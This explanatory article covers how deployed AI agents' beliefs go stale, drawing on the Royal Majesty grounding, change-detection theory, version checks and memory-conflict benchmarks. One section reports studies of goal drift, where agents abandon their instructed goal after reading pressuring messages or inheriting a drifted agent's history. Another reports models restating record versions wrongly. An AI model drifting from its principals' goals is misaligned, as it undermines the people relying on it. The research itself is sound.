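# Detecting when a deployed AI agent's picture of the world has gone stale

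## What it means for an agent's picture to be out of date

An autonomous agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. Examples include a ship's autopilot and a language model that searches the web, reads an inbox and books travel. The agent's actions depend on its picture of the world, which is everything it currently treats as true of its surroundings, whether held in a memory file, a map or an estimate of position. Information reaches the picture through feeds, which are any channels from a sensor to a search tool. Because feeds fail and the world changes, the picture can become wrong while every component keeps running and no error message appears. Navigators and control engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, and builders of language-model agents now face it too.

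### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At noon on 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to the cable from the ship's GPS antenna, which worked loose at its connector about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then fell back on dead reckoning, extrapolating from the last known position using the ship's heading and speed. Dead reckoning doesn't account for wind or current, and an east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship steadily off its track. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it to be (31 km, according to Bhatti and Humphreys, *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*). Nobody was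 hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The bridge had a check for bad position data. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoned position, compared it continuously with the receiver's, and sounded a loud alarm if the two were more than 200 metres apart. But the autopilot and receiver took heading and speed from the same instruments, so once the receiver had lost the satellites, both devices were making the same calculation from the same data. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), a letter sent two months after the accident, describes the two results as "virtually identical".

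In symbols, let $x_0$ be the last good position, $v$ the velocity from the shared instruments and $c$ the push of wind and current. Then

$$x_{\text{receiver}}(t) \approx x_{\text{autopilot}}(t) \approx x_0 + \int_0^t v\,ds, \qquad x_{\text{ship}}(t) = x_0 + \int_0^t (v + c)\,ds.$$

The residual, which is the difference between what an agent's model predicted and what the feed reported, stayed close to zero here while the error, $\int_0^t c\,ds$, kept growing. The ship lost the satellite signal for good at about 13:12 on the first day, so its 17-mile error built up over roughly 33 hours, an average of half a knot, or 16 metres a minute. A check against the ship's true position with a 200-metre limit would have raised an alarm within about a quarter of an hour.

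The receiver signaled the fault by marking its data as invalid, showing two small abbreviations on its screen and chirping for one second. But the autopilot's designers had expected a failed receiver to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same coordinates, and had not programmed the autopilot to read the marker. The receiver was in the chart room behind the control console, and the installer had connected no external alarm. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the plots were not an independent check. A radio-navigation set on board that did not rely on GPS showed the correct position when the crew consulted it after the grounding.

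The officers also had evidence from outside the instruments. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably another buoy, well to the west, that happened to appear at the expected time and bearing. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. Lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. The NTSB concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display", and faulted their overreliance on the bridge system, the system's design, and their training.

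### Where a tool-using agent keeps its picture

A language-model agent runs a loop: it observes, stores, plans and acts, then observes again. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes one turn of the loop as

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t).$$

At step $t$, an input $x_t$ arrives, such as a user's message or a tool's output. The function $\mathcal{R}$ reads the relevant parts of memory $M_t$. The model $\pi_\theta$ combines these with its current goals $g_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The function $\mathcal{U}$ then updates memory with the feedback $o_t$ and any reward signal $r_t$.

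These equations do not include the actual state of the world, $s_t$. Du compares $M_t$ to a belief state, the term in decision theory for an internal summary that stands in for a reality the agent cannot see directly. Divergence is the gap between the agent's picture and $s_t$. The agent cannot compute this gap because it learns about $s_t$ only through the same feeds that may be at fault, so any check has to rely on indirect evidence. The agent's actions also determine what it observes and writes down next, so one bad entry can, as Du warns, pollute the store for many steps.

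The picture is spread over several places, and they go out of date differently:

- Model weights hold what the model absorbed in training, such as last year's prices or the old interface of a software library. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) contrasts this kind of memory with stored text, which people can see and edit. A fact in the weights has no entry to open and no date on it.
- The context window is the text in front of the model on each call, which *AI Meets Brain* (2025) treats as working memory. A web page that the agent fetched at step 3 may still be there at step 300, looking as current as everything else. Where software condenses a long history to make it fit, rare details vanish with each pass, an effect Du calls summarization drift.
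- Long-term memory persists between sessions in files or databases. It can hold records of events, general facts distilled from them, and reusable procedures. Distilling has a cost here: three dated corrections may become the single line "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY", and the dates can get lost on the way. Procedures age too. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, notes that changes in tools and data formats can break a stored skill "without any modification to the skill itself".
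- Cached tool results are saved answers to earlier calls, which software reuses to save time or money. The agent often has no way to tell a saved answer from a new one.
- Maps record where things are. In the benchmark of *When Memory Lies* (2026), an agent moves over a grid whose cells can change after it has noted them, one line of text per coordinate. The stale share averaged between 9 and 14 per cent across three settings, so most of what the agent remembered was still right.

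One fact can be stored in several of these places at once. If a customer moves house and the agent corrects its memory file, the old address may remain in a cached lookup and in the conversation so far. Du observes that stale recall can be worse than no recall. An agent with no address on file has a reason to ask for one, which an agent with an outdated address lacks.

### Four kinds of divergence

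An item in the agent's picture is stale if it was once correct and no longer is. This is the simplest way for the picture to diverge from the world. For example, a personal assistant has a note that its user commutes to an office every morning. Months later she mentions that her new job lets her work from home, but she never tells the assistant to delete the note. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict: a later observation invalidates an earlier memory without explicitly negating it, so the agent has to infer that the memory is out of date. Often the agent doesn't even have a later observation to infer this from, as when a shop has changed its opening hours and the agent hasn't checked them since.

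An agent can fix an expired item by looking again, but this doesn't help with a frozen feed, which keeps delivering old content as if it were current, through a fault or on purpose. Suppose a purchasing agent checks a database each morning to see how much printer paper is left, and the job that refreshes the database crashed on Tuesday. On Thursday the database still promptly returns Tuesday's figure, which looks plausible because paper stocks sometimes stay the same for two days. One remedy is a canary signal, a value that someone plants in the feed so that its absence reveals the fault. The Royal Majesty's receiver was a harder case because it delivered an old position plus an extrapolation. The coordinates kept changing plausibly, so the receiver never sent the repeated position that the autopilot's designers had counted on.

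In gradual divergence, the gap between the agent's picture and the world grows in steps too small to notice. For example, a stockroom agent subtracts every recorded sale from its count, while staff break or misplace an item or two a day without recording it. Each day's discrepancy is within ordinary counting error, but after three months the shelf holds roughly a hundred fewer items than the agent's count shows.

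In curated divergence, someone selects, withholds or fabricates what the agent receives. For example, an agent comparing hotels may read reviews on a site where the owner has hidden the bad ones. Every review it sees may be recent and genuine, but the resulting picture was never correct, so "stale" is strictly the wrong word. This kind differs from the others because the other party can adapt to the checks. Bhatti and Humphreys remark that "fraud is different from faults" and that backup systems built for obvious failures are likely to fail against a sophisticated and deliberate attacker.

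These kinds can occur together. After a cable broke on the Royal Majesty, the ship's feed presented old information as a live fix, and the ship's estimated position gradually diverged from its true one. Bhatti and Humphreys show that deliberate deception of a ship's GPS can look like the effect of slowly changing ocean currents, so the error is both curated and gradual.

### When the agent itself has changed

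All four kinds concern the agent's picture of the world. A change in the agent's goals or habits is a separate problem, though researchers often call both "drift". *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of language-model agents, defines goal drift as a tendency to deviate over time from the goal in the original instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studies it in a simulated stock market, where agents are told to maximise profit and receive accurate stock data, while messages in the context press them to cut emissions instead. An agent that follows those messages has an accurate picture but pursues the wrong objective. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had the opposite problem, because it kept to its programmed track throughout but worked from a false position. In Du's notation, goal drift involves $g_t$ and $\pi_\theta$, while a stale memory involves $M_t$.

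The distinction affects what a monitor can detect. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes three changes in agents' behaviour: they depart from the original intent, their coordination with each other breaks down, and they develop unintended strategies. It proposes a stability index based largely on comparing an agent's behaviour with its own earlier behaviour. An agent on a frozen feed could score very well on such an index, because its inputs don't change and it has little reason to behave differently. A more informative test is to give the agent a correct picture and check whether its behaviour becomes correct.

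Both problems can arise through the agent's context. Menon and colleagues found that models that kept to their goal when working alone often drifted from it after inheriting the record of past actions of a weaker agent that had drifted.

### How to judge a check

A check monitors some quantity and raises an alarm at a time $\tau$, usually when the quantity crosses a threshold. Three numbers measure how well the check works.

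The false alarm rate says how often the check fires when nothing has changed. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, define it as

$$\text{FAR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\infty$ is the average over a world in which no change ever comes. The denominator is the average run length to a false alarm, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) states the usual requirement as a floor under it. A check that runs every minute with an average run length of 10,000 will disturb somebody for no reason about once a week.

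Detection delay is the time from the start of a divergence to the alarm. A common definition takes the average delay, given that the check has not already fired, for the least favourable starting time $n$:

$$\sup_{n \ge 1}\ \mathbb{E}_n[\tau - n \mid \tau \ge n].$$

This is a count of observations, and the time between observations varies a great deal. Xie and colleagues point out that a delay of 60 samples is two months if samples are daily and one second if they arrive 60 times a second.

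Error at alarm is the gap between the agent's picture and the truth when the alarm sounds. If the gap grows at a steady rate, the error is that rate multiplied by the delay. At the Royal Majesty's average drift, an hour's delay meant half a mile of error, and it would mean far more for an aircraft in a strong crosswind. Bhatti and Humphreys argue that most fault-detection methods are designed to minimise the time to detection, when they should be designed around the risk of a dangerous error going unnoticed. A ship slightly off its track in a wide channel is in no added danger however long the error lasts, but once it is outside the channel even a short delay can be too long.

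Improving one of these numbers usually worsens another, because a single threshold controls all of them. Xie and colleagues give an example in which the average of a stream of random readings rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th reading, a shift too small to see by eye. With the threshold at 2, their running statistic raises the alarm 60 readings after the change. A threshold of 1 would catch the change much sooner, but would also have set off a false alarm at reading 112. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) states that trying too hard to avoid false alarms causes a long delay.

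There is a mathematical floor under the trade-off. If the data are independent and the permitted false alarm rate $\alpha$ is small, no check can achieve an average delay, in the sense just defined, much below

$$\frac{|\log \alpha|}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)},$$

where $D$ measures how different the data look after the change ($f_1$) from before it ($f_0$). Going from one false alarm per thousand observations to one per million therefore doubles the minimum delay. A fainter change makes $D$ smaller and the wait longer.

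Tolerating more false alarms leads people to ignore alarms. The Royal Majesty's officers had often seen the receiver's warning abbreviations during brief spells of poor reception, and the NTSB suggests they may have learned to pay them little attention. The alarm threshold also determines how large an error can grow before anyone is warned. Near Bermuda, the officers expected GPS and the separate radio-navigation set to disagree by half a mile to a mile in normal use. An alarm set to sound when they disagreed by more than 200 metres would have sounded almost constantly. A limit of a mile and a half would have prevented those false alarms, but at half a knot the ship would have drifted for about three hours before the alarm sounded.

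*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes comparing detectors by plotting the greatest damage an undetected attacker can do against the average time between false alarms. Varying a detector's threshold traces out a curve, because settings that produce fewer false alarms also let an attacker do more damage undetected. One detector is better than another if its curve is lower, meaning it limits the attacker to less damage at the same rate of false alarms.

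## Checking how old information is before acting on it

The simplest check on an item in the agent's picture of the world is its age. When the agent reads an item, software records the time and sets a limit on how long the agent may rely on it. Before acting on an item older than its limit, the agent reads the source again. The check takes little computation and needs no second source. Choosing the limit is harder, because a share price, a weather forecast and a street address go out of date at very different speeds.

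### From a rate of change to an expiry time

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out the mathematics for web crawlers, the programs that keep a search engine's copies of web pages up to date. They assumed that a page changes at random moments, independently of earlier changes, at an average rate $r$. The probability that a copy of age $a$ is still current is then

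$$P(\text{current}) = e^{-ra}.$$

If the crawler refreshes the copy every $I$ units of time, the age climbs from zero to $I$ and drops back. Averaging the probability over one such cycle gives the fraction of the time that the copy is current:

$$\frac{1}{I}\int_0^I e^{-ra}\,da = \frac{1 - e^{-rI}}{rI}.$$

If a page changes once a day on average and a crawler refreshes its copy daily, $rI = 1$ and the copy is current about 63 per cent of the time. The page changes several times on some days and not at all on others, and after each change the copy is wrong until the next visit. With an hourly refresh, $rI = 1/24$ and the figure rises to about 98 per cent, but this requires 24 times as many reads. Keeping a copy current 80 per cent of the time takes slightly more than two visits per change.

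These are averages over the whole cycle, and an agent about to act needs to know about one particular moment. Just before the daily refresh, the chance that the copy is still current is only 37 per cent. Solving the first formula for $a$ gives the oldest acceptable age for a chosen level of confidence $p$:

$$a_{\max} = \frac{-\ln p}{r}.$$

For the same page and 95 per cent confidence, the limit is about 74 minutes. If the action depends on five such facts that change independently, their rates of change add together and the limit falls to about 15 minutes.

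To test the assumption that pages change at random, Cho and Garcia-Molina crawled about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the intervals between changes closely followed the predicted exponential curve. Daily visits could not show the intervals for pages that changed more than once a day. Some pages may also change on a schedule, which the formula doesn't describe. For example, a copy of a price list that is replaced every Monday at nine should expire at that time. The rate is also an average of past changes, so a limit based on ordinary train delays will be far too long on a day of heavy snow.

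A crawler with a limited number of visits must also choose which pages to revisit. Cho and Garcia-Molina considered five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with a limit of five visits a day in total. The plan that keeps the most copies current visits each of the four slower-changing pages between 1.14 and 1.36 times a day and never visits the fastest-changing one. A copy of a page that changes very often soon goes out of date, so the crawler does better to use the visit elsewhere. An agent shouldn't always copy this policy, because the crawler is maximising average accuracy across a collection, whereas an agent about to buy a share needs that share's current price, however soon it will change.

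### Age of information and age of incorrect information

Network engineers have a standard measure for this, which Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, trace to work on safety messages between cars. If $u(t)$ is the timestamp of the freshest update that has arrived by time $t$, the age of information is

$$\Delta(t) = t - u(t).$$

The age of an agent's latest reading rises steadily until a newer one arrives, then drops. If a sensor takes a reading every ten seconds and each reading takes two seconds to arrive, the age drops to two seconds on each arrival and climbs to twelve before the next, averaging seven. Sending readings more often lowers the average only up to a point, because too many messages form a queue and each one is old by the time it arrives.

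The timestamp has to record when somebody or something observed the source, which may be long before the agent received the result. If a search tool returns a page that it saved three weeks ago, the information is three weeks old, even if the search took only a fifth of a second.

Plain age also keeps growing while the copy is still right. Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, proposed a measure that starts counting only when the copy becomes wrong. Let $X(t)$ be the true value, $\hat{X}(t)$ the agent's copy and $V(t)$ the last moment at which the two agreed. In its simplest form the measure is

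$$\Delta_{\text{AoII}}(t) = \big(t - V(t)\big)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\hat{X}(t) \neq X(t)\},$$

where the last factor is 1 if the copy is wrong and 0 if it is right. Their example is a monitor that believes a machine to be at normal temperature. While that is true the penalty is zero, however old the last reading. Once the machine overheats, the penalty grows with every minute that the monitor doesn't know, as the damage would. This is closer to what people care about, but a deployed agent cannot calculate it, because the formula contains the true value. It is useful to engineers who design an update schedule, or who test an agent in a simulation where they know the truth. The agent itself has only the plain age and an estimate of $r$.

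### Version checks before a write

An agent that changes shared data can avoid guessing how quickly that data changes. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file and spends forty turns planning and testing changes. At turn 15, a colleague corrects a server address in the file. The agent's context still holds the old address and, as *CoAgent* (2026) explains, will keep it until the agent rereads the file or is notified of the change. When the agent writes the whole file back, it restores the old address, and nobody sees an error message. In an experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry under a rule that the last write wins, and all 20 trials produced silent overwrites.

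A version check prevents this as follows:

1. The file store keeps a counter for each file. When the agent reads the file, the store returns the text together with the counter, say 7.
2. The colleague's edit raises the counter to 8.
3. The agent submits its new text, marked as based on version 7.
4. The store compares 7 with the current 8, refuses the write and returns the current text.
5. The agent reapplies its change to that text and submits it as based on version 8. If nobody else has written in the meantime, the store accepts it and raises the counter to 9.

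The check and the write must form one indivisible operation, so that nothing can change the record between them. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested separate steps on a real database by rereading the record, checking it in the application, and then writing. When they timed another write to fall between the check and the write, 45.5 per cent of decisions ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check.

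An edit can be wrong even when its own file hasn't changed, for instance if it calls a function in another file whose arguments a second agent has just altered. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, therefore built a system that records the version of every file an agent has read and refuses a write if any of those files has since changed. The refusal comes with a list of what changed, and the agent gets a short reservation on the file so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. On a benchmark of 16 code repositories, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an average test pass rate of 82.5 per cent with this system, compared with 63.8 per cent when each worked on a private copy to be merged later and 66.4 per cent for a single agent. The version check probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the agents also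 shared one workspace and left each other notes in the code. With two other models, a single agent had a higher average pass rate than the system, though the system still passed more tests in total.

Version checks can also raise false alarms. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that is about to promote a data snapshot to live use because it has passed validation. The record's version number rises if the snapshot fails a second validation, but it also rises if an auditor adds a note, and the check then blocks a promotion that is still safe. The researchers compared three conditions that a database could test at the moment of writing. Across 1,600 trials with harmless changes, a check for any change anywhere in the system blocked every write, and a check on the record's version blocked 80 per cent. A check on the facts that make the action safe (validation passed, not yet promoted,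 policy allows it) blocked none. All three stopped every unsafe write that the listed facts covered. But somebody has to write that list, and when the researchers added five hazards that it didn't cover, the check of facts missed all five.

The software that serves a read should keep the record's version number, because a model may report it wrongly. In tests where three small models supplied the number themselves, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes. One of them, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7 per cent of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the check passed. When the software kept the number, the same proposals led to no unsafe writes.

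A check that runs only when an agent writes data will miss decisions the agent passes on without writing anything. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes an agent that reads a support ticket, decides who should handle it and passes the decision on. Another agent revises the ticket in between, and the first agent's outdated decision goes forward unchecked. This happened in 3 per cent of the sessions in a small pilot. An agent can instead lock an item before reading it, so that nobody else can change it until the agent has finished. Locking makes others wait, but it is the better choice when the delay matters less than losing a long and expensive stretch of model reasoning.

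### The gap between checking and using

An email or a bank transfer has no version number that would let the system reject it if the agent's information is out of date. The agent can only check again shortly before acting, and something can still change in between. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) were the first to study it in language-model agents, in *Mind the Gap*. They examined the correct sequence of tool calls for 66 multi-step tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, taken from an existing benchmark. In 56 of the tasks, an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on it being unchanged.

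Their three countermeasures had modest results:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage "check first, then act" plans lowered the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that watched for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25 per cent of the exposed cases in the benchmark's own sequences, and 14 per cent in those that the agent actually produced. It knew only the descriptions of the tools, and nothing of what the user had asked for.
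- Fusing two calls into one shortened the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs with an exposed sequence fell from 12 to 8 per cent.

"Exposed" here means that a change at the wrong moment would cause an error, however rarely that happens. The first formula gives a rough estimate of how often it would. For something that changes once a day, the chance of a change within 1.7 seconds is about one in 50,000. Gaps this short matter mainly for things that change by the second, or when somebody deliberately times the change. Research is still thin. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on the subject. The second paper found the same weakness in ten open-source agents that operate a web browser, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

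The gap can also last for hours. In an example from Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the electricity company announces a power cut that will reach the restaurant's district before then. The choice was right when the assistant made it. Merimi and colleagues split the age of a fact at the moment of action into the part before the decision, $\Delta_{\text{fresh}}$, and the part after it, $\Delta_{\text{act}}$:

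$$P(\text{current at action}) = e^{-r\Delta_{\text{fresh}}}\; e^{-r\Delta_{\text{act}}}.$$

By looking up a fact just before deciding, an agent can be sure it is current at that moment, but the fact may still change before the plan is carried out. If a fact changes once a day on average and a dinner is nearly seven and a half hours away, the chance that the fact will still be true at the dinner is at most about 73 per cent.

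The remedy is to keep watching for news after the decision. Merimi and colleagues had a model list the events that would overturn each choice when it made it, then checked incoming news for those events. In a test with 128 fictional decisions, half of which later news should have reversed, this method delivered 92 per cent of the notices that should have changed a decision. Models nearly always changed course when they received one, but some also changed course when they shouldn't have. Even when they received only news related to the plan, Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B abandoned every plan for which the disruption would end before the activity began, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of these plans.

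### Whether models notice that time has passed

Many agents have no software that enforces an expiry time, and the model decides whether to look again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested how well models make this decision. Their dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from planetary data, which hardly changes, to stock-market orders, which change by the second. GPT-4o generated the conversations from handwritten examples, and the researchers checked its output by hand. In each conversation, the agent has already looked something up and could answer the user's last question from that result or look again.

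Every conversation comes in three versions that differ only in the time before the last question. The gaps are around three seconds, three minutes and three hours in the fastest settings, and three minutes, three days and three months in the slowest. Students and paid crowd workers judged whether the agent should answer directly or do a new lookup, and could also lean slightly towards either. At least five people judged each version. The researchers discarded surveys from people who repeatedly wanted a new lookup after a short gap but not after a longer one. They then kept only the 3,016 cases out of 5,592 that had a clear verdict. People preferred a new lookup in 1,112 of these and a direct answer in 1,904.

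The score averages a model's success rate on the two groups, so guessing earns 50 per cent. Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation look identical and, as expected, the best of 18 models scored just above 55 per cent. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 per cent, even though the researchers had removed the cases on which people were undecided. Most models made more lookups of every kind when given timestamps, including lookups people thought pointless. Stating the elapsed time, so that models didn't have to calculate it, raised the scores of a few models by 1 to 4 points but made no difference for most.

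Models also made more lookups in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was about the same, which suggests they were using the number of turns as a stand-in for time. Step-by-step reasoning barely helped. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4 per cent of cases.

A general reminder in the instructions to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini considerably, but most others hardly at all. Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models, of at most 8 billion parameters, on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and all five improved greatly in settings that had not appeared in training. The 18 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The scores also measure agreement with what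 people would do, which can differ from whether the fact had changed. TicToc tests only whether a model checks again, while memory benchmarks test whether it notices that a newer observation contradicts an old note.

In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) gave a small model questions with an explicit rule, such as whether to reuse a saved result that expires after a given time. Before training, the model chose the right action 37 per cent of the time, whether or not the prompt stated the elapsed time. After training on prompts that stated it, the model scored 98.9 per cent. A version that received the time as a number fed directly into its internal activations scored 93.1 per cent. A few lines of ordinary code apply the same rules without error, so Siavoshian and colleagues recommend code for simple expiry decisions.

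### What a timestamp cannot show

An item's age doesn't show whether it was ever correct. An expiry time would not have caught the Royal Majesty officer's report of a buoy he had never seen, because the report was false from the start.

An agent's clock can also be wrong. When Siavoshian and colleagues gave their model an elapsed time taken from a different question, its accuracy fell to 33.2 per cent, compared with 55.1 per cent when it was given no elapsed time. When the wrong time pointed to a different available answer, the model chose that answer about nine times out of ten.

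A frozen feed defeats the check more thoroughly, because it can put a new time on old content. The purchasing agent's stock database stopped refreshing on Tuesday, but if the agent's software records the time of its own query, Thursday's answer looks a few seconds old. Using the database's own "last updated" field would expose the fault, unless a nightly job rewrites that field without fetching new figures. Signing the timestamps, a technique that belongs with canary signals, doesn't help if the system that signs them is the one that has stopped updating. Version checks also fail if both the read and the comparison use a copy that no longer receives changes, since the two numbers will always match. An age check on the messages from the Royal Majesty's receiver would likewise have found them all fresh.

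## Comparing what the agent remembers with what it now sees

Looking again helps an agent only if it notices when a new observation contradicts something it has stored. Software can check for this by testing whether the stored claim and the new observation can both be true now. It can run the check at write time, when a new observation arrives and may overturn stored entries, or at read time, comparing entries with the latest observations before the agent uses them.

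A memory may hold thousands of entries, so a write-time check usually draws up a shortlist of entries that seem related to the new observation and has a language model judge only those. It corrects an outdated entry with probability

$$P(\text{corrected}) = P(\text{shortlisted}) \times P(\text{judged outdated} \mid \text{shortlisted}),$$

and an entry that it misses stays in memory, looking as sound as before. A read-time check examines only the entries the agent is about to use, but has to repeat the work at every use.

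### Explicit contradictions

The comparison is easy when a new statement openly replaces an old one. *StateFuse* (2026) used 282 questions involving conflicting statements, taken from an existing memory benchmark. Keeping only the latest statement gave correct answers to 97.5 per cent of them, the same share as storing both versions and marking the conflict.

The rule works only if the software can tell when two statements describe the same fact. "Dentist on Tuesday at ten" and "Dr Patel has moved me to Thursday" can describe the same appointment but share no words, and software that files them as separate facts will keep both. *StaleBench* (2026) examines this problem in detail. In one comparison, two versions of the matching step ranked the same statement first for all 468 queries and differed only in the other statements they passed to the model. When the statements had no dates, the model's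 accuracy differed by 65.6 percentage points between the two versions.

*MemConflict* (2026) tested six existing memory products on several kinds of conflict and found that none was best on all of them. *EMIR²* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmark's questions about facts that had changed over time, the best system answered 50 per cent correctly and the worst 12 per cent.

### The STALE benchmark

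Many changes reach an assistant only by implication, as with the user whose new job let her work from home. Chao and colleagues built their STALE benchmark from 400 such implicit conflicts, on more than 100 everyday topics. In symbols, each has the form

$$m_n \models_K \neg v_o(a),$$

which means that the new message $m_n$, combined with common knowledge $K$, implies that the user's attribute $a$ no longer has its old value $v_o$.

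In a direct conflict, the earlier and later messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user says she lives in Seattle, and later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the later message concerns a different attribute, but the change affects the earlier one too. For example, a user who cycles to work every day says he broke his leg playing basketball. He doesn't mention commuting, but the assistant should stop planning bike rides for him.

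A language model wrote the pairs of messages, an automated judge rejected pairs that were implausible or too obvious, and human experts reviewed and edited the rest. The researchers expanded each message into a conversation and placed the two among unrelated conversations, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Each scenario comes with three queries, 1,200 in all:

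- a question about the old belief, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
- a request that presupposes the old belief, such as a maintenance plan for the bike he rides every day;
- an ordinary request that mentions neither message, such as a commuting plan for this week.

A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human judges 95.8 per cent of the time. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

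| Conflict and query | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | LightMem | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: asked outright | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| Direct: presupposed | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Direct: ordinary request | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Propagated: asked outright | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
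| Propagated: presupposed | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Propagated: ordinary request | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2 per cent, the highest of any model without a memory system. On direct conflicts, it was right 92 per cent of the time when asked outright, but only 30 per cent of the time when the question presupposed the old state. For example, it could usually work out that the user had left Seattle, but it usually went along with a request that assumed the user was still there. Users seldom presuppose something false about their own lives, so this weakness probably matters more when the request comes from another program or from a plan the agent wrote before the change.

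To see why models fail, Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen models. Attention weights determine how much each part of a text influences the processing of another. The models gave little attention to the earlier conversation when processing the later one, so there was not much sign that they reconciled the two as they read. On ordinary requests, correct answers were associated with relatively more attention from the question to the newer conversation. This is a correlation in two fairly small models, but it would help explain why a question worded around the old state so often gets an answer based on that state.

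### Retrieved but not acted on

Adding a memory system did not solve the problem. Of the five existing systems Chao and colleagues tested, only LightMem scored higher than GPT-4o-mini on its own.

LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5 per cent of the queries that asked about the old state or presupposed it. But even when it retrieved that evidence, it failed on 99 per cent of the queries that presupposed the old state. It also failed on 78.6 per cent of ordinary requests where it had retrieved the new evidence, even though the old evidence ranked first much less often for those requests.

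The problem began at write time. When the new message arrived, LightMem's shortlist of three related entries included the outdated one in 60.5 per cent of cases, and the model flagged only 3.3 per cent of those outdated entries as needing an update. By the formula above, the write-time check corrected about 2 per cent of outdated entries. In the remaining cases, the old and new versions both stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current.

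### Settling the conflict when the news arrives

Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM to make that decision explicitly at write time. It files memories under a fixed scheme of topics, such as health, location and routine, and handles each new conversation as follows:

1. A language model extracts anything that might change the user's situation.
2. The software collects old memories on the same topic, memories on topics that the change could affect, and a few others that resemble it. After a house move, for instance, it also looks at commuting.
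3. The model gives each collected memory one of four labels: keep, stale, replace or unknown.
4. When a query arrives, the answering model may rely only on active memories. Stale ones serve as history, and an "unknown" label stops the model from falling back on the old value.

CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from queries that asked about the old state or assumed it still held. On ordinary requests CUPMEM scored 32 and 43 per cent, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an assistant could have the right address stored and still plan the wrong commute.

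A stronger underlying model seems to help with this. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned STALE's propagated conflicts into a different task, in which an agent leaves a team, four teammates change the shared plans, and the agent returns with its old notes. In a small trial with Qwen3.5-122B, a 2026 model, CUPMEM scored 75 per cent on ordinary requests and 81 per cent overall. These scores are only roughly comparable with the original table because the task changed.

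The paper's own method, TRACE, runs when the agent returns. A model scans the changes made while the agent was away for any that might affect a note, then judges each suspect pair of change and note separately. On the propagated conflicts, TRACE scored 52 per cent with Qwen3.5-122B, 54 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 89 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. The best alternative in the main comparison, which did not include CUPMEM, scored 30, 27 and 70 per cent with the same models. TRACE brought no consistent gain where teammates had recorded replacements explicitly, which matches the *StateFuse* result.

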